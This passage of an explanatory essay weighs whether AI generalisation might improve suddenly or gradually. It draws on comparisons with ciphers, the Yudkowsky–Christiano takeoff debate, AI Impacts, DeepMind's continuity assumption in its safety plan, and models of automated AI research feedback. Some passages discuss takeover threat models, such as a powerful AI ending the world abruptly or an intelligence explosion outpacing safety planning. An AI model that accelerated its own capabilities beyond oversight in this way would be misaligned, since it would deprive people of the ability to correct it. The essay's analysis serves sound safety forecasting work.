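RL for language models has similar problems. Developers usually generate a model's attempts with one program and update its weights with another. The two programs should assign the same probability to each token, but their probabilities differ because they round numbers differently. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a training run in which this mismatch kept the reward from rising. The team traced the problem to the last layer of the network and stored that layer's numbers more precisely, after which the reward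 rose. Of these cases, this one best fits the comparison with ciphers, because a rounding error was enough to prevent learning.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) made the same correction in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with a milder result. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised their estimate of the success rate that training would eventually reach from 52% to 61%. The same flaw can therefore stop learning in one system but only lower the final success rate in another. Many of the other details the team tested mainly affected how much computation the model needed to improve, and hardly changed how good it would eventually become.

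These cases support part of the argument, because they show that researchers can wrongly dismiss a good method over a small mistake. They give much less support to the idea that the last correction would produce a general learner, because each correction brought an agent up to the level its method could reach on the tasks in question. For example, the Seaquest agent still learned only to play Seaquest after it could see the fish again.

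Brains are the only general learners we can examine, and they tolerate a lot of error. People's brains differ in size and detailed wiring. Alcohol interferes with the signals between nerve cells throughout the brain, yet a slightly drunk person can still reason, just a little less well. Some children who have most of one half of the cortex removed to treat severe epilepsy still learn to talk and walk.

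A defender of the comparison can reply that surgery removes part of the hardware but leaves the algorithm unchanged. If a company switches off half of its computers, the other half still run the same correct program. This is a good reply to the evidence from surgery, but a weaker one to the genetic evidence. Genes help to determine how nerve cells grow, connect and change with experience, so they are closer to the program. Thousands of common genetic differences each have a tiny effect on intelligence test scores, which suggests that many small changes to the design make it slightly better or worse. Some rare mutations in a single gene cause severe intellectual disability, so some parts of the design are essential, but many people with these conditions still learn language and everyday skills.

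### Code that runs but is insecure

A cipher program can also seem to its user to work perfectly while protecting nothing. Many ciphers turn the key into a long string of random-looking bits, called a keystream, and combine it with the message. The rule for combining them, written ⊕, gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. To get a fresh keystream for each message, the program combines the key with a number that it must never use twice with that key.

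If the program uses the number twice, two messages get the same keystream. Suppose the keystream is 1100 and the messages are 1010 and 0110. The encrypted messages are 0110 and 1010. An eavesdropper who combines these gets 1100, the same result as combining the two original messages, because the keystream cancels out. Anyone who knows or can guess one message can then read the other. Both messages still decrypt normally for their intended recipients, so neither the sender nor the recipients notice anything wrong.

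Schneier (2016), in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt*, gives a rule that others have named after him: people can always design a cipher that they can't break themselves. He was writing about an experiment in which Google researchers trained a neural network to encrypt its communications without teaching it any existing cipher. The network devised a form of encryption, but Schneier judged that it wasn't any good. Similarly, if developers can't think of a situation in which their agent fails, this may only mean that they haven't thought of the right one.

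The Amidar agent, which did badly once a single line segment changed, is a comparable case in RL. It seemed to have learned the game, but its skill depended on irrelevant details of the board. This kind of error makes an agent look better than it is, whereas the original argument concerns a nearly correct learner that researchers overlook because it looks worse than it is. Evidence that agents fail in new situations therefore doesn't show that they are one correction away from success.

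A correction could still cause a sudden improvement in held-out environments, with the agent's test score rising to meet a training score that stayed high throughout. This would roughly resemble grokking, in which a network improves on test data long after it has fitted its training data. But testing the agent in held-out environments shows the size of the gap beforehand, and the scores usually fall between complete failure and complete success, whereas an eavesdropper can't partly read a well-made cipher.

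### Searches that get no signal

Cryptographers work hard to hide whether a guessed key is nearly right. If a statistical pattern reveals this, they treat it as a flaw and change or abandon the design. The lack of a signal is deliberate and isn't a general property of complicated programs.

Programs that produce random-looking numbers leave patterns in their output when their designers had no reason to hide such patterns. NCC Group's *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning* describes training a neural network on xorshift128, a simple generator that was never meant for cryptography. The network learned to predict 95% of the bits, or all but about two in each number, while random guessing would get half right. The researchers could try to improve on this partial success. The designers of a secure generator, by contrast, aim to ensure that no practical method does noticeably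 better than guessing.

Unlike ciphers, learning algorithms are designed to make use of partly correct solutions. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This works only if slightly better weights give a slightly better result. Trained networks also still work when their weights are approximate. Engineers often store a language model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, which makes the weights slightly inaccurate, but the model usually loses only a little of its ability. Rounding a cipher's key in the same way would make its output useless.

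Gradient descent searches for good weights, however, while researchers search for a good learning algorithm. Even if the weights can be improved gradually, researchers may not be able to improve the algorithm gradually, since it could contain a design choice that can't be found by following a gradient. Khatri and colleagues found that most changes to the algorithm made training somewhat more or less efficient, which suggests that researchers usually do get graded feedback. The defender can answer that this is only true of known methods, which researchers found by following partial success, and that any method that can't be found that way would still be undiscovered.

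This answer may be right, but it creates a problem for the prediction of a sudden jump. A search that gets no signal isn't likely to end soon. An attacker who tries 128-bit keys one by one, for example, won't have an unexpected breakthrough next year. Taken strictly, the comparison suggests that researchers would never find the general learner. A sudden discovery requires a search short enough to finish but long enough that nobody sees the end coming, and the comparison with ciphers gives no reason to expect one.

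Programmers write working ciphers by following a published specification, not by searching blindly. The specification for AES includes worked examples with the correct values after each round. The final output doesn't show how close a faulty program is to being correct, but a programmer can compare the program's intermediate values with those in the examples, find the first round where they differ and look for the mistake there.

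No such document exists for general intelligence. The nearest thing might be the brain. Byrnes expects researchers to work out the cortex's algorithm, which fits the comparison better than a search by trial and error does. A nearly correct copy of the cortex's design might do nothing useful until it was complete. But neuroscientists can measure the brain's intermediate activity as well as the behaviour it produces, so they too could check a copy piece by piece.

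AI Impacts discusses a similar idea, that AGI may have no working low-quality versions, just as half of a word processor is no use as a word processor. It says it doesn't understand the basis for this claim well enough to explain it. It replies that if an ideal general intelligence would be much smarter than a human, then humans are imperfect versions that work. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the human brain could be running the complete core algorithm on limited hardware. But it does show that general intelligence can exist at a moderate level, so a finished algorithm need not be enormously capable from the start.

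### Adding parts and multiplying them

Two simple formulas make the disagreement more exact. Suppose that a learner has ten parts, such as memory, exploration and planning, and that the quality of each part, q, runs from 0 (missing) to 1 (perfect). If the parts contribute separately, performance is their average:

P = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀) ÷ 10

If each part needs all of the others, performance is their product:

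P = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

In the purest form of the cipher argument, each of ten parts either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. When nine work, their average score is 0.9 and the product of their scores is 0. Adding the tenth raises the average by a ninth and the product from 0 to 1.

Progress looks different if the parts can be mediocre. Suppose every part starts at 0.5 and improves by 0.05 a year, and performance is scored out of 100.

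| Year | Quality of each part | Performance if parts add | Performance if parts multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 70 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 80 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 90 | 34.9 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 95 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

When the parts multiply, almost two thirds of the total performance comes in the last two years. At the pace of the first four years, the last year's gain would have taken nearly 60 years. This is a very large discontinuity relative to a straight line through the early scores, but the final years were slower than an exponential trend would predict, because performance grew by a factor of 2.6 in the first year and only 1.7 in the last. Necessary parts can therefore make growth feel sudden without any single step being unusual, but a true jump needs at least one part that is all-or-nothing.

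The early progress might also be hard to notice. If one part improves from 0.50 to 0.55 in year 0, the product rises by a tenth, from about 0.10% to 0.11%. On a test with 1,000 tasks, the agent would complete about one task either way, and random variation would hide the improvement. Researchers could see it easily by testing the part by itself, as some benchmarks do for abilities such as exploration, but only if they know what the parts are.

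How much an agent loses without a given part also matters. An agent with no long-term memory may still function, because its developers can let it write notes to a file. If each missing part only divides performance by some fixed number, discovering the last part multiplies performance by no more than discovering the earlier ones did, as with the 20 discoveries that each double a learner's efficiency.

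A real agent could combine the two formulas. Half of its performance might come from separate skills that add up, and half from a general learner that needs all ten parts. With nine perfect parts and one missing, it would score 45 out of 100, and adding the last part would raise the score to 100. This seems the most defensible version of the comparison, because it allows for AI that is already useful and improving steadily before the jump. The jump is also smaller when the separate skills account for more of the performance.

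### Environments that behave like hash functions

Cryptography also gives a separate result about generalisation, which concerns the agent's environment rather than its program. A hash function turns data into a scrambled string from which the original is very hard to recover. In an appendix to their paper on benchmarks, Irpan and Song use such functions to build environments where an agent can memorise its training but can't practically learn to generalise.

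One of their constructions is like a building with 2²⁰ rooms, or about a million. Each room has a true number, but its door shows a scrambled version of it. At the start of each run, the agent learns the target room's true number and sees the scrambled number of the room it is in. It can move to any door in one step, but it doesn't know which one belongs to the target room, the only room where it gets a reward.

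During training, the agent can try doors until it gets the reward and then remember the answer. After training on 1,000 different targets, it goes straight to any of them. On a new target, the chance that it already knows the door is about 0.1%. If the scrambled number were always the true number plus seven, a few examples would be enough to work out the rest. With hash-like scrambling, the examples show no usable pattern, so the agent has to learn the door for nearly every target. Each extra bit doubles the number of rooms, so there are soon too many for any agent to learn.

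Irpan and Song point out that this agent can easily predict what it will see next, since it chooses the next door number itself. An agent can therefore model its observations accurately and still fail completely to generalise. In a second construction, the agent sees the true room numbers, but each action takes it to a room that looks random, so learning to generalise is about as hard as learning to predict where the actions lead.

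Their definitions are informal, and the building example needs slightly more than they require. The agent has to know what the target's number looks like after scrambling, so predicting new scrambled numbers from old ones must be impossible in practice. A function can be hard to reverse without having this property. Cryptographers believe that functions with the property exist, but nobody has proved it.

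Such a function is hard to learn mainly because of the computing power required, not a shortage of data. A short program with a 128-bit key could do the scrambling, and a few dozen examples would usually rule out every wrong key. Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program, would soon make good predictions. An efficient learner can't check 2¹²⁸ keys, so it would do no better than chance on targets it hadn't seen.

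This limits how closely a general learner could resemble a correct cipher program. The cipher program works on every possible message, but no practical learning algorithm can generalise in every possible environment, or even in every environment that a short program can generate. The result doesn't rule out agents suddenly reaching human-level generalisation, because people can't predict the scrambled door numbers either.

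## The case for gradual improvement

People who expect gradual improvement think a slightly worse version of a valuable technology is easier to build than the finished one and worth almost as much, so somebody builds it first. They therefore expect incomplete general learners to be valuable, whereas a sudden jump is likely only if such learners are nearly useless. Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008. Christiano has since become the view's main defender, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones.

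### A worse version usually comes first

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay online in 2021, and their exchange quotes much of it. Christiano's argument is about incentives. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise half as much and train an AI that could only transform the world, because the owner would then have had six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, so ability should rise through a series of products, each of which pays for itself.

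Christiano applies this to what he calls universality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. On the sudden view, AI stays limited until it crosses this threshold and then takes off. He replies that if universality is so useful, designers will sacrifice other things, such as speed or low cost, to get it early. The first agent to learn as broadly as a person would then be clumsy, perhaps so slow or expensive that people still did most jobs better. In 2018 he thought developers could already build universal learners but didn't bother, because the systems would be very slow and universality wasn't yet important to performance.

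In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that the size of any jump depends on how early people build the first version of a technology. If they build it before it could matter much, it becomes important gradually. His example was Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but he cared about how much it could do for a programmer, and he thought it was still not useful. He expected a succession of slightly less bad coding assistants that would speed up programming a great deal before AI overtook people.

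Christiano also proposed a test for gradual progress, which is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" path would require growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. AI Impacts looked for past periods in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a span four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC, when the figures are little better than guesses. In the Industrial Revolution, the slower doubling did come first.

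### Why investment smooths progress

Even if a technology improves steadily, its usefulness might jump. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that value for money would still hardly change, and illustrates this with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If existing guns manage 100 metres a second, manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500, and will keep going until the new gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed may then jump, but the buyer pays a much higher price for the much better gun.

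AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit the argument to some extent, because they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

If AI Impacts' argument is right, value for money should improve smoothly, but technical measures, such as bullet speed or an agent's score in held-out environments, can still jump. A developer could therefore close much of the generalisation gap in one step, provided that the step was so expensive that the new agent was at first only slightly better value than the old one.

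Investment has this effect only if crossing the threshold is expensive. If a gunsmith could reach 500 metres a second just by reshaping the barrel, value for money would rise a hundredfold at once. Someone would probably have found the trick long ago if thousands of gunsmiths had been searching, but three could easily have missed it.

The equivalent in AI would be an idea that a small group developed cheaply and that developers could immediately run in data centres built for language models. AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brings unusually large gains, developers will normally be using huge amounts of it already. It makes an exception for cases where the opportunity to gain from hardware appears suddenly, for instance because someone has discovered a single general algorithm, which is close to what Byrnes expects.

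Christiano accepts that neglected technologies are easier to improve. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he used this to explain the rapid progress in the board game Go, which came as work moved from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He thought general AI would be different because companies would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research. But an industry's total spending is weak evidence about a method that hardly anyone in it is working on. AI Impacts claims that jumps are rare, but it excludes measures that nobody is trying to improve. Its example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could soar if one rich person took an interest. Plenty of people want AI that learns better, so the goal isn't neglected, though a particular method of achieving it might be.

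### Simple ideas and high starting points

AI Impacts also argues that a large jump is unlikely even if intelligence rests on one algorithm. The argument for a jump is that people might find a simple, valuable technology in a single step, and that step would be large. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. Even if simple inventions cause more than their share of discontinuities, any given simple invention is still unlikely to cause one.

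This is a good reply to the claim that simplicity alone makes a jump likely, but it is a weaker guide to how large a jump would be. Most simple inventions do one job, whereas a general learning algorithm would be useful in nearly every job. Its effects could therefore be unusually large even if such jumps were no more common than usual.

Another argument is that a new technology can "start high". The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a smaller one first. The first general AI might similarly start out with a great deal of some important quality that no earlier machine had. Some people expect this because they think general AI can't exist in a working but low-quality form, a claim AI Impacts admits it doesn't understand. It offers two guesses at the reasoning: the necessary insights may be so few that anyone with some of them soon has the rest, or early versions may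 exist but have no use. The comparison with ciphers is meant to support the second guess. AI Impacts rejects this argument without being able to fully reconstruct it, which makes its reply weakest on the part of the sudden view that most needs an answer.

Competition with people could also create a threshold. People do most of the world's work, so the economy could change abruptly when an AI goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better, even if nothing special happens inside the AI. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill and that an AI's advantage will vary from task to task. An agent would probably overtake slow learners before fast ones, and match people at learning bookkeeping before it matched them at learning plumbing. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters across all tasks. Learning from little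 experience is plausibly such an ability. If nearly everyone is far better at it than any machine, and people differ only slightly from one another, an improving AI could pass through the whole human range quickly.

AI Impacts describes how uneven skills could lead to sudden improvements. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive alone, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. Similarly, an agent held back mainly by poor generalisation might already have superhuman speed and knowledge. If so, once it could learn new work as well as a person, it would be much better than a person overall.

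AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation, so much of the benefit arrives early. But it concedes that this doesn't work for every strength. Human drivers can't use a computer's quick reactions if the computer can't drive safely. The more an agent's strengths resemble navigation, the smoother the change would be.

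### What a jump would do to older measures

AI Impacts' main answer to "starting high" is that an important new ability should also move some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Broader measures tend to change more smoothly. For example, AI Impacts expects the distance people can travel per dollar to jump more for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and more for all scooters than for transport in general.

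But a broad measure can miss a real change. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until a powerful AI ended the world within seconds. He argued that regulators and bureaucracies limit growth more than technology does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and production take most of the time. World output could therefore stay on trend after AI's abilities had departed from their own trend. This objection is stronger against Christiano's test, which uses actual output, than against AI Impacts' example, which uses the *ability* to make a profit. But abilities are harder to measure than output, and a company may hide an ability it has not yet used.

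Narrow measures can also overstate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the length of task that benchmark scores suggest AI can complete 80% of the time with figures for real research work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which Naam attributes to real work being much messier. A jump in benchmark scores might therefore bring only a small improvement in useful work. But a later jump is still possible, because something is stopping agents from applying the abilities they show on tests to real work, and poor generalisation could be part of it.

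### Planning for continuity

Google DeepMind bases much of its safety planning on gradual progress. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, which they call approximate continuity. They do not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one year, ten years' worth of progress in that year would still count as continuous.

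They argue that when thousands of people work on a problem, it splits into many smaller ones. Sometimes these can substitute for each other. If 100 separate projects each usually add one point to a score in a year, and one of them unexpectedly adds 20, the total gain is 119 instead of 100. In other cases each part depends on the rest, as on a car assembly line. If ten stations can each handle 100 cars a day, making one of them ten times faster leaves the output at 100. Either way, a breakthrough on one part has a limited effect on the whole.

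The assembly line can also improve suddenly. If nine stations can handle 100 cars a day and the tenth only 10, fixing the tenth raises output from 10 to 100. A sensible manager would notice the slow station early and improve it bit by bit, so large imbalances should be rare where people understand the production process. Generalisation could be AI's slow station. Researchers know it is a weakness and are working on it, but they may not know how to fix it.

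*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* challenges the idea of many separate problems, arguing that a new component in an AI's basic design could improve its performance in every domain at once. This makes the ability to generalise "lumpy", meaning that a lot of work may achieve little before a small addition achieves a lot. If so, progress in different domains would not average out. The essay's evidence is weak. It relies partly on people's experience of "aha" moments, and a commenter replied that much of the evidence people use for abrupt takeoff fails under closer examination.

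Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument against their own assumption. A model might need to reason coherently for a certain length of time before it can gain a whole set of abilities. In one real example, asking a language model to write out its reasoning before answering improves its results only once the model is large enough. But this threshold is the point at which one method overtakes another, and average performance with written reasoning rises smoothly as models grow. Other technologies have thresholds too, and large discontinuities are rare, so Shah and colleagues expect crossing a threshold to make little difference.

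Their plan can cope with some jumps, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model might suddenly become good at one kind of puzzle but still have other weaknesses that keep it from doing much with the skill. A sudden closing of the human generalisation gap would be much harder to cope with, because it would improve the model's performance almost everywhere.

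The plan also assumes that developers keep using today's general approach, in which systems acquire abilities through learning and search with ever more computing power. A completely new approach could bring different problems and a different rate of progress, and Shah and colleagues say they would then have to fundamentally rethink their plans. They think this is unlikely soon, because the current approach has most of the money and expertise, and its continued success gives researchers less reason to look elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect few serious rivals. But they also mean that few people would have worked on a rival that did succeed, so investment would have done little to smooth its progress.

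### Smooth progress, uneven consequences

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. In the 2021 exchange, he asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and he couldn't think of one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might similarly achieve very little.

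A nuclear reactor shows how a small change can have this effect. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation's size to that of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky concedes that the first self-sustaining reactor had a precursor that was almost critical, but points out that it existed only an hour earlier. On this view, even if a slightly worse AI always comes first, that is of no practical help.

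The nuclear chain reaction is a strong example against assuming that smooth inputs have smooth effects. It is weaker evidence that sudden changes will be a surprise, because the engineers could measure the multiplication factor as it approached 1. The reaction also depends on feedback, in which neutrons produce more neutrons. An improvement in an agent's learning doesn't automatically produce further improvement, so a sudden closing of the generalisation gap would need a different cause unless the agent were improving its own design.

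Christiano's examples have a related weakness, because anyone looking back can usually find something that changed smoothly. Yudkowsky complained that every process has some step that is continuous on some level. Christiano, for example, proposed measuring progress in Go by how fast ratings rose with time or with research spending. Allowing for spending is reasonable, but having two possible axes makes it easier to find a smooth curve afterwards. Shah and colleagues admit to a similar problem with measures of AI ability. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 37%. Task completion can therefore appear to jump while accuracy per step rises smoothly. Users usually care about completion, and researchers may think of the smoother measure only after they have seen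 the jump.

### What would change their minds

AI Impacts treats the question as open and lists evidence that would change its view. It would find the one-algorithm argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause discontinuities. It would also expect more jumps near general AI if recent AI progress had included even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people were working to improve. Shah and colleagues would treat a shift to a new approach as the decisive evidence.

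Christiano wrote in 2018 that he would be fairly persuaded by an argument for sudden AI progress if it were as strong as the argument for expecting a discontinuity from nuclear weapons. In 2021 he named some outcomes that would count against his view. One was an AI transformation on the scale of building a Dyson sphere (a structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy) as early as 2025. Another was human gatekeepers slowing research so much that AI never doubled the pace of the whole field. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

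Christiano's forecasts have since become much more urgent. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. But he expects this to come from the automation of AI research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour, rather than from the discovery of a missing algorithm. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same future in 2016.

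If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and world output doubled in a single year soon afterwards, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by his own 2018 standard. He could still be right that weaker versions come first, but they would have had too little time to transform the economy.

Other people who expect slower progress have also come to take rapid change seriously. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a "slow" takeoff as going from automated science to an unrecognisable world within a few years, with physical industry as part of the feedback loop. The economist Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. Yet in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert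 before 2029.

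## The case for fast progress through automated AI research

On the third view, no single improvement has to be large, because AI systems that do AI research could find better learning methods so quickly that the gap closes within months. Patel (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

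Automated AI research could bring fast progress even if no core algorithm is missing. Thousands of automated researchers could try small changes to how agents explore, remember and learn from mistakes, and keep the ones that help. If a core algorithm is missing, they might find it sooner, and fast progress would then end in a real jump.

### The feedback loop

A simple model shows when such a process would speed up. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does on a fixed set of chips, and let R be all the research anyone has done so far. Suppose that

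S = Rʳ

where r is the returns to research, meaning the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. If AI systems do all the research, the pace of research is proportional to S. With suitable units, the two assumptions together give

growth rate of S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so growth gets faster as the software improves. If r is less than 1, the exponent is negative and growth fades. At exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a constant rate.

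The reason is that each doubling of S doubles the pace of research, but the next doubling also takes more research. When r is 0.5, it takes four times as much, so AI researchers who work twice as fast need twice as long. When r is 2, it takes only about 1.4 times as much, so they finish in about 70% of the time. If the first doubling takes six months, the next few take:

| Doubling of S | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 2 |
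|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All five | 186 | 30 | 17 |

In the last column, progress would become infinitely fast after about 20 months. That can't happen, so something outside the model has to stop it, such as a limit on how good software for those chips can be.

Even the last column has no discontinuity in the strict sense. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take about 20 months instead of the 60 needed at a steady doubling time of six months. That puts the software a little over three years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. The distinction might not matter to people living through those 20 months, and AI Impacts concedes that a fast enough loop would be "much like a discontinuity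 from our perspective".

AI Impacts nevertheless found the argument unconvincing, because positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. It said it might change its mind if it had strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if models based on current data implied very fast growth.

### Signs that the loop has started

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Patel, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by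 the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work.

METR's finding is the most informative of these because it concerns the speed of progress. The other figures measure how much companies use AI, and an agent-day spent on a failed experiment counts as much as one spent on a breakthrough. But a single doubling of speed isn't enough to determine r, because research would also have sped up at first if r were 0.5, and then slowed as the remaining ideas became harder to find.

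The finding weakens Byrnes's claim that the sudden jump will come before AI is good enough to speed up AI research. AI now seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, even though language models still need far more training data than a person. Byrnes could answer that he meant AI that invents new approaches by itself, and that helping with well-defined tasks is a much smaller achievement.

### Machines that discover learning algorithms

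The clearest case of a machine improving RL itself comes from Google DeepMind. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes a system that searches for the rule by which agents learn.

The system has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a population of agents plays video games, and each agent adjusts its own neural network based on the results of its actions. People normally write the rule for these adjustments. In this system, a second neural network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's experience and produces targets for the agent to move its policy and predictions towards. In the outer loop, the program estimates how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' learning, then changes it in a way that should help them earn more reward. The agents continue learning under the revised rule.

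Oh and colleagues let the meta-network determine some of what the agents should predict. The resulting predictions captured upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's choices were about to become.

The researchers named one rule Disco57, after the 57 Atari games used to train the meta-network. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier rule designed by people. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it, including Procgen, the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack.

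These results show that the *rule* generalised, not that an agent did. On each new game, a new agent started with no skill and learned by playing, as agents do under any other rule. This is like a person learning NetHack with good study habits but without using anything they know about Atari. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well a trained agent copes with an unfamiliar environment. It is more relevant to the human generalisation gap, because a better rule could reduce the experience an agent needs.

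The evidence points towards steady gains. The discovered rules improved as the researchers used more training environments and more computing power, and Disco103, from a larger and more varied set of 103 environments, was stronger than Disco57. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had trained a similar but weaker system only on toy environments, and the rule it found achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. Five years later, with much more training, a discovered rule beat the best human designs.

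The method is partly responsible for this pattern. The outer loop follows small improvements, so it can find a rule only if nearly correct versions of it already work nearly as well. If a general learning algorithm resembled a cipher, this kind of search would miss it. People also chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs, which excludes very different ideas about learning. Language models that write code could search more widely, because they can propose a whole new algorithm at once, but they would still need a way to tell which failed proposals were nearly right.

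### Two forecasts from inside the industry

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, much like the recent run of AI results in mathematics. His main evidence was OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

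"Conceivably" makes this a weak forecast, and it covers only pretraining, while much of the recent progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, with much of the gain due to RL. Very rapid progress in pretraining would give RL a better model to start from but wouldn't necessarily make RL itself generalise better.

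Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with figures from his own company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress drove most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that this figure includes RL, although one reply points out that the strongest models may have used more.

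If better methods produce most of the gains, automated researchers could contribute a lot. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true, because a company may run many experiments to find the method for one efficient training run.

"Algorithmic progress" can also include better training data, which may do less to close the human generalisation gap than a better learning method would. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public data sets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The experiment used small training runs and mostly easy multiple-choice tests, so the proportions may differ for the largest models. If they are similar,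 much of the recent progress came from better data. AI systems can help to produce such data, but training on it doesn't necessarily make a model a quicker learner.

### Experiments need compute

AI research needs chips to run experiments, so a researcher who has ten times as many ideas but no more chips must leave most of them untested. The simple model omits this limit, because it assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the software.

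Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. With the same chips, a hundred times as much labour makes progress only about 13 times as fast. The formula also offers another explanation of the doubled speed at Anthropic. Labour could have grown about 3.5-fold on unchanged hardware, or labour and compute could each have doubled. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

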